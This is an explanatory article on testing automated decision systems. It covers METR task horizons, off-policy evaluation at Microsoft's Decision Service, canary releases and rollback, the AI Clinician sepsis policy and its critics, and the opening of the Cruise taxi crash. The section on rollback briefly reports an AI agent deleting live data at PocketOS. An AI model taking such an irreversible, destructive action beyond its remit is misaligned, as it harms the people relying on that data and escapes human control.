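On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures don't fit a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon predicts 9% success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, well below the measured 50%, and the 50% horizon predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, above the measured 80%.

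Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose a model fails at a rate of 0.1% a minute on half of all tasks and 5% a minute on the other half. Within each half, success takes 3.1 times as long to fall to 50% as to fall to 80%. Across all tasks, success falls to 80% at about 10 minutes, because of the harder half, but reaches 50% only at about 57 minutes, a ratio of nearly 6. A wider spread of difficulty would raise the ratio further.

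Self-correction could also contribute, if a model that gets through the early part of a task has usually understood it and can fix later mistakes. The two horizons alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent, since a model may do in one step what takes a person an hour.

Newer models have longer horizons. On METR's revised tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, but a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the later Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. At its 50% horizon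 a model still fails about half the time, and an automated decision system with that failure rate is rarely fit to run without supervision.

### Testing the whole run

A single-step score looks much better than the long-task performance it implies, and it is an unreliable basis for forecasting that performance. If a policy makes 10 errors in 1,000 test steps, its true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Over 100 independent steps, that range implies a success rate between 16% and 62%, before allowing for self-conditioning or self-correction.

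Testing on held-out expert data has the same weakness as testing a crime forecast on past patrol records. A policy can match the expert's recordings almost perfectly without having learned how to steer when the car is at the edge of the road.

Developers can instead let the policy act in a simulator or staging environment and count how many complete runs succeed. They can start some runs with the car already on the roadside verge, or change one of the policy's actions, and see whether it recovers. If 300 varied runs all succeed, the failure rate on runs of that kind is probably below 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, a policy that makes thousands of runs a day could still fail dozens of times, and the 300 test runs may not include a rare, irreversible mistake.

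## Microsoft's Decision Service: tests on logged data and live users

Choosing the top story for a news page is easier to test than steering a car, because one poor choice barely affects the next. A developer can judge a policy for choosing stories by its average result over many decisions. The Decision Service, a system from Microsoft Research, made such choices for tens of millions of readers of Microsoft's news site MSN. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* how the system could also use its past choices to estimate how well a new policy would do before any reader saw the stories it chose.

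### How the service chose stories

MSN's editors first selected and ranked a few dozen articles. The service then handled each visit to the homepage as follows:

1. MSN's server sent it the context, meaning what the site knew about the reader. For logged-in readers this included age, location and the topics of stories they had clicked on. For others it was only location.
2. The service picked an article for the most prominent position. It followed its current policy 67% of the time and picked at random the other 33%.
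3. It recorded the context, the article and the probability with which it had picked that article.
4. It waited ten minutes for a click, which counted as the reward.
5. It used the completed record to improve the policy, and sent MSN a new version every five minutes.

The random picks probably led to some lost clicks, but without them the service would have had no data on articles its policy never chose, much as a bank that never lends to a certain group has no data on whether its members repay. The picks were also fairly safe, since the editors had approved every article on the list.

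### Failures in earlier systems

Agarwal and colleagues had seen similar systems go wrong, often because of faulty records. Sometimes an editor or another program replaced the chosen article, and the system logged the replacement with the original article's probability. Sometimes a database updated a reader's history after the decision, so the record no longer matched the data the policy had used.

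The Decision Service team took a day of MSN data and reproduced in it four errors they had encountered themselves. For each error, they trained a policy on the faulty records, estimated its performance from those same records, and compared this with an estimate from separate, correct records. When the data had no errors, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

| Error | How they simulated it | Estimates differed by a factor of |
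|---|---|---|
| Log shows a replacement, not the original choice | Replaced 10% of choices | 3.0 |
| The choice itself becomes an input | Added an input marking the chosen article | 8.7 |
| An input changes after the decision | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| An input disappears | Removed readers' demographic details | 2.4 |

The second error was the worst because the policy learned to rely on a marker that exists only after the decision. Ordinary software tests could easily miss all four errors, since the program keeps running and the records look normal.

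The Decision Service avoided these errors by recording everything when it made each choice. It also stored which version of the policy made each decision and how it generated the random numbers. Engineers could therefore replay a day's decisions exactly and look for the point where the replay differed from the original.

### Estimating a new policy from old choices

The recorded probabilities make off-policy evaluation possible. The developer goes through the log and keeps the cases where the new policy would have made the same choice as the old one. Each reward in those cases is divided by the probability of the logged choice, and the total is divided by the number of all cases, N:

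estimated value = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the cases where the policies agree

To see why this works, suppose a reader would give reward r under the new policy. The old policy had probability p of making the same choice, so the reward enters the sum with probability p and counts as r/p when it does. Its average contribution is p × r/p = r, which is what the new policy would have earned. The same inverse-probability weighting can correct crime records for uneven patrols.

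Suppose the old policy showed 1,000 users one of two options, each with probability 0.5. The new policy would have made the same choice for 500 of those users, 60 of whom clicked. Each click counts as 1/0.5 = 2, so the new policy's estimated click rate is 120/1,000, or 12%.

Here the simple click rate among the 500 gives the same answer, because every choice had the same probability. Now suppose the old policy usually showed sport, while the new one would show sport to the 500 younger users and politics to the 500 older ones.

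| | Chance that the old policy agreed | Agreements | Clicks | Clicks after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 0.9 | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| Older users | 0.1 | 50 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | | 500 | 60 | 200 |

The 500 agreements again include 60 clicks, but the estimate is now 200/1,000, or 20%. The simple rate of 12% is too low because it mostly reflects the younger users, who click less.

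If nobody recorded the probabilities, the developer has to do without them or infer them from the log. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* that, in the worst case, the average squared error then grows roughly in proportion to the number of options the new policy might choose.

The log must also contain everything that influenced both the old choices and the outcomes. The Decision Service met this condition by making its own random draws, but doctors' records may not meet it. If doctors tend to give a drug to patients who look strong and don't record that impression, the drug will seem more effective than it is.

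### When a choice is rare

Suppose the old policy made the new policy's choice only 1% of the time. In a log of 1,000 users, the two policies would agree for about ten users, and each click from those users would add 10 percentage points to the estimated click rate. If the new policy's true click rate is 12%, there is a 30% chance that none of them clicked, which gives an estimate of zero, and about a one-in-three chance of at least two clicks, which gives an estimate of 20% or more. The method is correct on average over many logs, but a developer usually has only one.

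MSN's settings could produce weights of this size. With 20 articles to choose from, any article the policy did not favour had a 1.65% chance of selection, so a click on it would count about 61 times, compared with about 1.5 times for a click on the favourite. Sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment for sepsis, are even harder to evaluate from logged data because the probabilities multiply.

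Capping the weights reduces swings in the estimate but can bias it, as Taufiq (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. Another method, which Ma and colleagues analyse, uses the plain average reward for some options and weighting for the rest.

### Releasing on the lower bound

A developer who tries 100 policies on the same log and releases the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Suppose all 100 have a true click rate of 10%, and the log covers 1,000 users with two equally likely options. A typical estimate will be off by about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 100 estimates would be about 13.5%.

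Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose a stricter rule. The developer calculates a range around each policy's estimate, and releases the new policy only when the bottom of its range is at least as high as the top of the old policy's. The range extends on either side of the estimate by about

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where n is the number of cases, V is the variance of the weighted rewards, and δ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. The last term depends on b, the largest possible reward divided by the smallest probability.

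In the first example above, suppose the old policy's click rate is 10% and both click rates stay the same as the log grows. With δ = 0.05, the rule gives:

| Users in the log | New policy, estimated at 12% | Old policy, estimated at 10% | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2% to 17.8% | 5.7% to 14.3% | No |
| 10,000 | 10.5% to 13.5% | 9.0% to 11.0% | No |
| 20,000 | 11.0% to 13.0% | 9.3% to 10.7% | Yes |

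If one option had a probability of only 0.01, b would rise from 2 to 100. With 1,000 users, the last term alone would be 86 percentage points, so the rule would hold the policy back until there was far more data.

After 10,000 users, the new policy is probably better, and waiting for another 10,000 before adopting it would lose about 200 clicks. That is a small loss for a news page, but a hospital might reasonably accept more uncertainty to avoid delaying a better treatment.

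At any single check, the rule has at most a 10% chance of releasing a worse policy, since each of the two ranges has a 5% chance of missing the true value. A developer who checks after every user takes that risk many times. Testing more candidates also requires wider ranges, but by Agarwal and colleagues' formula, the range for 1,000 policies is only about 1.8 times as wide as for one. An A/B test that split the same users into 1,000 groups would make the ranges at least 32 times as wide.

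The rule also assumes that future users will behave like those in the log. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data. On the second day it earned 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained policy, and on the third day 46%. Even a very cautious estimate from one day's log can therefore be badly wrong two days later.

### Recent work on systems that write text

The method is harder to apply when the action is a piece of text, such as a headline or a reply to someone seeking help. The old system may never have produced the text that the new one would choose, so their choices almost never match.

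Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, get around this by sorting texts into a small number of types. Their method, PolicyLift, learns which type works best in each situation, but considers only types that the old system already produced with at least a set probability. It then generates texts with the old system until one is of the right type. If a fixed number of attempts fail, it uses an ordinary text from the old system. With a minimum probability of 5%, it would need at most 20 attempts on average.

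Schweisthal and colleagues proved that, without the cap on attempts, any true improvement from choosing better types carries over fully to the texts that users see. The developer must still estimate that improvement from the log, and the estimate can be wrong. The method also keeps the old system's faults. If one in 1,000 of the old system's supportive replies is harmful, choosing that type more often could produce more harmful replies.

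Average reward can hide such cases. A policy that earns 99 customers £1 each and costs the hundredth £50 looks profitable on average. Taufiq therefore develops methods that predict a range of outcomes for a given person, which would be more useful than an average where a few bad results matter a lot.

### Results at MSN and the service's successors

As well as testing on logged data, MSN ran A/B tests before adopting the service. These compared it with the editors' ranking, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. In one section of the homepage, clicks rose by more than 25% over two weeks. In another, with ten times the traffic, they rose by 5.3%. These are relative gains, so a 25% rise could mean going from 4 clicks per 100 views to 5.

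MSN made the service the default for logged-in readers in early 2016. Agarwal and Langford later reported a 26% gain. At the publisher Complex, clicks rose by more than 30% compared with its editors' choices, though the daily gain varied from 7% to 112%. All these figures come from the service's developers.

The service displayed running estimates for candidate policies alongside a safe alternative. Agarwal and colleagues suggested using these estimates to roll back a failing policy automatically. Several customers planned to add alerts, but none were using them yet.

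Microsoft released a public preview of a successor, the Custom Decision Service, in May 2017, according to Microsoft's *Multiworld Testing*. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* says it later became Azure Personalizer. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer set-ups in September 2023, and Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists its retirement date as 1 October 2026. Microsoft recommends that customers move to Learning Loop, an open-source alternative.

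Personalizer had an "apprentice mode", similar to shadow mode, in which it learned to copy the choices of the customer's existing system while users saw only the existing system's output. Microsoft advised switching Personalizer on fully once it matched those choices 60–80% of the time. This tests whether the software works and has useful inputs. It cannot show whether the new choices are better, because a policy that improves on the old system has to make some different choices.

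### How often changes succeed in A/B tests

Live tests are worth the trouble because developers are poor judges of their own ideas. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, and Stefan Thomke wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2017 that about a third of Microsoft's experiments had positive results, a third neutral and a third negative. At Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10–20% were positive. A positive result generally means that the new version beat the old one on the chosen measure by more than chance would easily explain.

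A low success rate also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 help and the rest do nothing. Tests that detect 80% of real improvements will find 80 of them. With the usual 5% standard for chance results, about 22 of the 900 useless changes will also appear to help. More than a fifth of the apparent successes are then false, so it makes sense to repeat a test before relying on a surprising result.

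### Canary releases and automatic rollback

An A/B test often gives half the users the new version, which is a lot if the version might be harmful. If a website has a million users a day and the new version seriously harms one in 10,000 of the people who use it, a test on half of them would seriously harm about 50 people on the first day. A canary release starts with far fewer users.

| | Full release | 1% canary |
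|---|---|---|
| People harmed per day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until a 95% chance of at least one case | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| Average number harmed by then | 3 | 3 |
| Further people harmed if withdrawal takes six hours | 25 | 0.25 |

The canary exposes a hundredth as many users, so the first case also takes a hundred times longer to appear. If the company could recognise that case and withdraw the version instantly, the canary would not reduce the number of people harmed. It helps because staff need hours to notice a problem, agree on the cause and act, and fewer users are affected during that time.

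Harms that also occur under the old version take much longer to detect. If one user in 1,000 normally complains and the new version raises that rate by 10%, a canary test on 1% of users needs about 80 days for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, while an even split needs a little over three days. Developers therefore often increase the new version's share of users in steps, to catch severe faults early and subtler ones later.

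Automatic rollback removes some of the delay. In the same example, 10,000 canary users would normally make about ten complaints a day, and the company might set the rollback to trigger at 20 in a day. Chance alone would trigger it about once in 290 days. A fault that tripled complaints would trigger it on 98% of days, but one that raised them by half would trigger it on only about one day in eight. Lowering the limit to 15 would catch the smaller fault on about half of days, but would also cause a false alarm roughly every 12 days.

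Rollback also works only if there is a good version to return to. At MSN, a policy from two days earlier would have lost more than half the clicks, so the editors' ranking would probably have been a better fallback. A canary release offers little protection against a single irreversible action, such as an AI agent deleting live data, as happened at PocketOS.

### What live tests can miss

A/B tests assume that the version one user sees does not affect another user's result. Suppose a concert with 1,000 seats would sell out anyway, and the ticket site shows a more persuasive page to half its visitors. Those visitors buy 600 seats and the rest buy 400. The new page appears to sell 50% more, although it only changed who got the seats. Showing the same page to everyone within a concert or city reduces this interference, but there are fewer concerts or cities than visitors to compare.

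The chosen measure may also be too narrow or too short-term. A sensational headline can attract clicks this week but drive readers away over the year. MSN checked for this by tracking how often people visited and how long they stayed, and neither fell during its two-week tests. Microsoft gives the example of a shop layout that gets more people to check out early but might reduce how much each of them spends. An A/B test can detect that reduction if the testers record spending, but it can't reveal harms that nobody measures, such as readers believing a false story.

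Some faults appear only at full scale. If a new version sends the database two requests per visit instead of one, a 1% canary adds only 1% to the load, while a full release doubles it and may bring the site down. Feedback loops can also stay hidden, because a policy that serves 1% of users contributes little of the data the system learns from. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring the system as they increase the new version's share.

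## Sepsis treatment: a policy judged from hospital records

A news site can judge a policy one story at a time, but in sepsis treatment each dose affects what the patient needs next. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors in intensive care give intravenous fluids to raise the patient's blood pressure and may add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving fluids first and starting vasopressors only if the pressure stays too low. The best balance between the two is still disputed.

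The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, estimated from hospital records that its policy would save more patients than the doctors' own decisions had. They did not treat anyone with it. They meant it to advise doctors, who would still choose the dose, so it is not strictly an automated decision system. Even so, its evaluation is a good example of what recorded data can and cannot establish about a long series of decisions.

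### How the AI Clinician chose doses

The policy came from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues took up to 72 hours of data for each patient, divided it into four-hour steps, and proceeded as follows:

1. They summarised each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar cases, and a patient's group at a given time was their state.
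2. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, one of which was zero. This gave 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and ignored any move seen fewer than five times.
4. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive 90 days after admission and −100 for one who had died. Nothing that happened before then earned a reward.
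5. An algorithm started with a random policy and kept improving it until no change of dose in any state would raise the expected reward.

If Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, the final policy is

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a)

The researchers built 500 such policies from different groupings of the data, using 80% of the patients each time. They estimated each policy's value on the other 20% and kept the policy whose estimate had the highest lower bound. They tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

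### What the 2018 paper claimed

The median estimate for the doctors' treatment in those other hospitals was 56.9 on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The policy would have given less fluid on average than the doctors did and used vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the policy needed testing in clinical trials.

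In Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote that the system had learned from the records of about 100,000 patients. That was imprecise, because more than 80% of those records were used only to test it.

A score of 84.5 is easier to judge as a death rate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough conversion. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were among the co-authors of that paper, which came out a few months before their own. If m is the death rate, T the average number of steps and γ a discount for each step of delay, then

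value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m)

The AI Clinician used γ = 0.99, and patients in the Boston data had about 14 steps on average. With these figures, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, and the policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Better doses of two kinds of treatment are very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, so the policy's estimate was probably far too high.

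### Why few patients match over many decisions

The estimate relied on inverse-probability weighting, the method Microsoft's Decision Service used for single choices. For a series of decisions, the weight of each patient's history is a product:

w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ), over all steps t

The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would give the dose the patient received, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would give it. If the new policy recommends exactly one dose in each situation, the top is 1 when the doctors gave that dose and 0 when they did not. One disagreement anywhere in the patient's history therefore makes the whole weight zero.

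If doctors chose the policy's dose 80% of the time, independently at each decision, the probability that a patient received the policy's dose at all 20 decisions would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, that would be about 115 people.

| Agreement at each decision | Matches after 5 decisions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 80% | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
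| 50% | 313 | 10 | 0.01 |

Actual agreement was much lower than 80%. Patients in the AI Clinician's test received roughly the recommended amount of fluid only 36% of the time, so the doses of both drugs matched at most 36% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues kept every patient in the calculation by evaluating a softened policy, which gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 combinations 1% of the time. But this adds very little information, because patients who received other doses still get very little weight. Suppose doctors chose the recommended dose with probability 0.8 and one alternative with probability 0.2. If the policy's 1% is spread evenly, a patient who always received the recommended dose would count almost 600 times as much as one who received the alternative just once.

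The effective sample size measures how much information is left. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate, and the usual formula is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 100 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 200²/10,100, or about 4. The result for all 101 patients then depends mainly on whether the patient with the weight of 100 lived.

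Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with nonzero weight, which can only be equal or higher. In their own sepsis experiment, an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the learned policy's doses throughout. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients.

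### Ways to improve the estimate

Researchers have developed several estimators that judge a policy more accurately from the same records. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the main ones and proposed two new ones.

The AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In the 80% example, each matching patient has a weight of about 87. If 130 patients match instead of the expected 115, and 104 of them (80%) survive, the plain method estimates survival at 104 × 87/10,000, or about 90%, only because more patients matched than expected. The weighted method gives 80%. However, when data are scarce, the weighted method is biased towards the doctors' policy. With only one patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is just that patient's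 outcome under the doctors' treatment.

A model-based estimator uses the records to build a model of how patients respond to treatment, then simulates the new policy on that model. The estimate is stable because it needs no weights, but if the model is wrong, adding more patients will not correct the error. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the model-based estimate of the learned policy's value was about 70. A policy under which nobody died would normally have scored about 50, and to reach 70 it would also have had to cut the average stay by more than half.

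The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision:

estimate = predicted outcome + average of w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

If the model predicts 85% survival under the new policy, but only 80% of the matching patients survived after weighting, the correction lowers the estimate to 80%. For a series of decisions, the estimator makes a similar correction at every step. It works well if either the model is accurate or the old policy's probabilities are known. Unlike the Decision Service, a hospital has to infer those probabilities from its records. The model depends on the same records, so a gap in them can make both the model and the probabilities inaccurate.

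Thomas and Brunskill's first new estimator divides the doubly robust weights by their sum, which reduces the swings further but adds a little bias. Their second, MAGIC, combines this estimator with the model. It computes estimates for several values of j, using the weighted records for the first j decisions and the model for the rest. It then mixes these estimates in the proportions that give the lowest estimated mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

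| Estimator | Error it reduces | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | Bias from the old policy's uneven choices | Doctors sometimes gave every recommended dose, with known probabilities |
| Weighted importance sampling | Large swings from a few heavy weights | Enough patients match for its own bias to fade |
| Model-based | Swings caused by weights | The model of patients is right |
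| Doubly robust | Swings, and bias from a faulty model | Either the model or the probabilities are right |
| MAGIC | Total squared error | The data are good enough to estimate each part's bias and variance |

In simulations where the right answer was known, MAGIC usually did about as well as the best alternative or better, sometimes with a far smaller error. But it estimates the model's bias from how far the model's estimate falls outside a confidence interval around the weighted estimate. If only a few dozen patients match, that interval is very wide, so even a badly wrong model may appear unbiased. For sepsis, MAGIC would probably rely on the model.

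### Hidden confounding

None of these estimators can correct for hidden confounding, which arises when doctors act on something that also affects the outcome but is missing from the records.

Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 100 of them are sicker. Whatever dose they get, 50% of the sicker patients and 90% of the others will survive. Doctors give a high dose to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others.

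| | Sicker patients | Other patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 80 | 20 | 58 of 100 |
| Low dose | 20 | 80 | 82 of 100 |

The high dose appears to cut survival by 24 percentage points, although it has no effect. Weighting does not correct this error because, according to the records, every patient had the same 50% chance of a high dose. A larger database would not correct it either, and would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

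Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can prove that the records contain every such factor, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they look at. Simplifying the data can also hide a factor that the hospital did record. Two patients who share one of the 750 states may have different histories, and a doctor who knows those histories may treat them differently.

### The critics and the reply

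Before the AI Clinician's publication, Gottesman and colleagues had shown that this kind of evaluation could favour absurd policies. With one weighted estimator, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than both the doctors' treatment and the learned policy, because the only patients whose treatment matched it had needed neither drug and were healthier than the rest.

They also questioned the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation. When they plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, they got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, which seemed to support their learned policy. But they got similar curves for a policy that recommended random doses and for one that recommended no treatment. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the gap mainly measured how much of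 a drug the patient had received, and sicker patients receive more.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The policies from the four later runs agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices.

Another worry was that policies in the experiments tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar criticism from 2019, that common treatments for severely ill patients have consistently poor results, so a rare treatment with a few lucky outcomes can look better.

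In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that in the 2018 paper's results, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one step, and the summary may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor. A policy could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

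Jeter and colleagues then built their own version of the policy, using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The policy had a high estimated value, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

The AI Clinician's creators replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), stressing that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. They objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, and that one patient's chart proves little. They conceded that four-hour intervals were coarse, but described them as a compromise with the available data.

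They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy counts only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This makes that bias unlikely, but the AI Clinician's estimate still rests mainly on patients whose doctors happened to treat them as it would have, and those patients may be unusual in other ways.

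As evidence that the policy avoided unusual doses, the paper reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. A dose that doctors choose 5% of the time may be safe, but it is very hard to evaluate from their records. If doctors agreed with the policy 5% of the time at every step, only one patient in 8,000 would receive the recommended dose at three decisions in a row.

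They also checked their model of patients by simulating 2.5 million histories under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. This suggests that the model represents ordinary care well, but it is much weaker evidence about treatments that doctors seldom gave, because the model had little data on them.

### Later policies

Researchers continued to develop treatment policies for sepsis but had the same difficulty evaluating them. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced AI Clinician II and reported that it beat both the doctors and the original system on three off-policy estimates. For one of these, the researchers had to cap each patient's weight at 10 billion. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) noted that reliable benchmarks for the newer methods "remain elusive".

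*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different model on 6,928 patients, using weighted importance sampling. Overall, the model's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, it was 2.98 points lower. This lower value could be due to chance, but the model did worse relative to doctors in this group than in other patients, and that difference was statistically significant. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that doctors most need help with such complex cases.

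### What a silent trial can reveal

In a silent trial, doctors treat patients as usual without seeing the software's advice. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for such a trial in four intensive care units at two NHS trusts. The researchers aimed to check that the software worked reliably in real time. They also planned to record the doses doctors chose and have other intensive care doctors assess the results.

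ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* reports that off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data from this first study, XP1, with names removed. It also describes a planned second study, XP2, in which the AI Clinician would run on bedside computers. Trial registries are often out of date, and it is unclear whether XP1 has finished. The XP2 entry refers to XP1 in the past tense, but as of April 2026, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* still listed it as enrolling.

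A silent trial can reveal missing or late data. Hospital databases often record a blood test under the time a nurse took the sample, although the result may arrive hours later. The AI Clinician therefore learned partly from results that doctors did not yet have. Komorowski and colleagues tested whether this mattered by delaying the slow results by four hours, and the estimated value barely changed. But when a system is in live use, some results may never arrive, or a hospital may measure something in different units.

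Reviewers can also pick out odd recommendations, such as a large volume of fluid for someone with heart failure, before anyone acts on them. They can count how often the policy's recommendations differ from staff decisions and look for patterns. A difference alone does not show which choice is right, and a policy that always matched staff decisions would be of little use.

Silent trials cannot show whether patients would do better under the policy, because every patient receives the doctors' treatment. If the policy recommends a vasopressor but the doctor gives only fluids and the patient dies, nobody knows whether the vasopressor would have helped. Comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy against the rest would suffer from the same hidden confounding as the hospital records.

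When a sepsis treatment policy is tested on hospital records, its mistakes cannot compound, because the data at each step come from a patient whom doctors have been treating. The same is true of a driving policy tested only on an expert's recordings.

### What doctors do with the advice

In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues also tested how the model's advice affected the decisions of 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician made decisions on up to six complex written cases, with the model's advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

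| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made much better choices than the one recommended. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring dose, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than doses further from the recommendation. Some said the advice made them think harder about the case. But no type of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice, and because the cases were written, the results cannot show whether patients would survive.

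A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of the policy and the doctors who use it, but it would need many patients. If 20% of patients die under usual care, a trial needs about 1,800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, and about 12,000 to detect a fall to 18%. Doctors who see the advice for one patient may apply what they learn to patients who are meant to be treated without it, so researchers might have to randomise whole intensive care units, which would require even more patients.

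## Cruise: a driverless car after a crash

By 2023, Cruise's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers through San Francisco. On 2 October that year, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. A rule meant to make the taxi safer after a crash then caused it to drive on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

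Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports after blacking out parts of Exponent's. Both firms were working for the company under investigation, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied.

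### Two collisions in three seconds

At about 9:29 pm, the empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across Market Street. A woman was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event | Taxi's speed |
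|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan's roof | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The taxi starts moving again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

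To avoid hitting her, the taxi would have had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane. People typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

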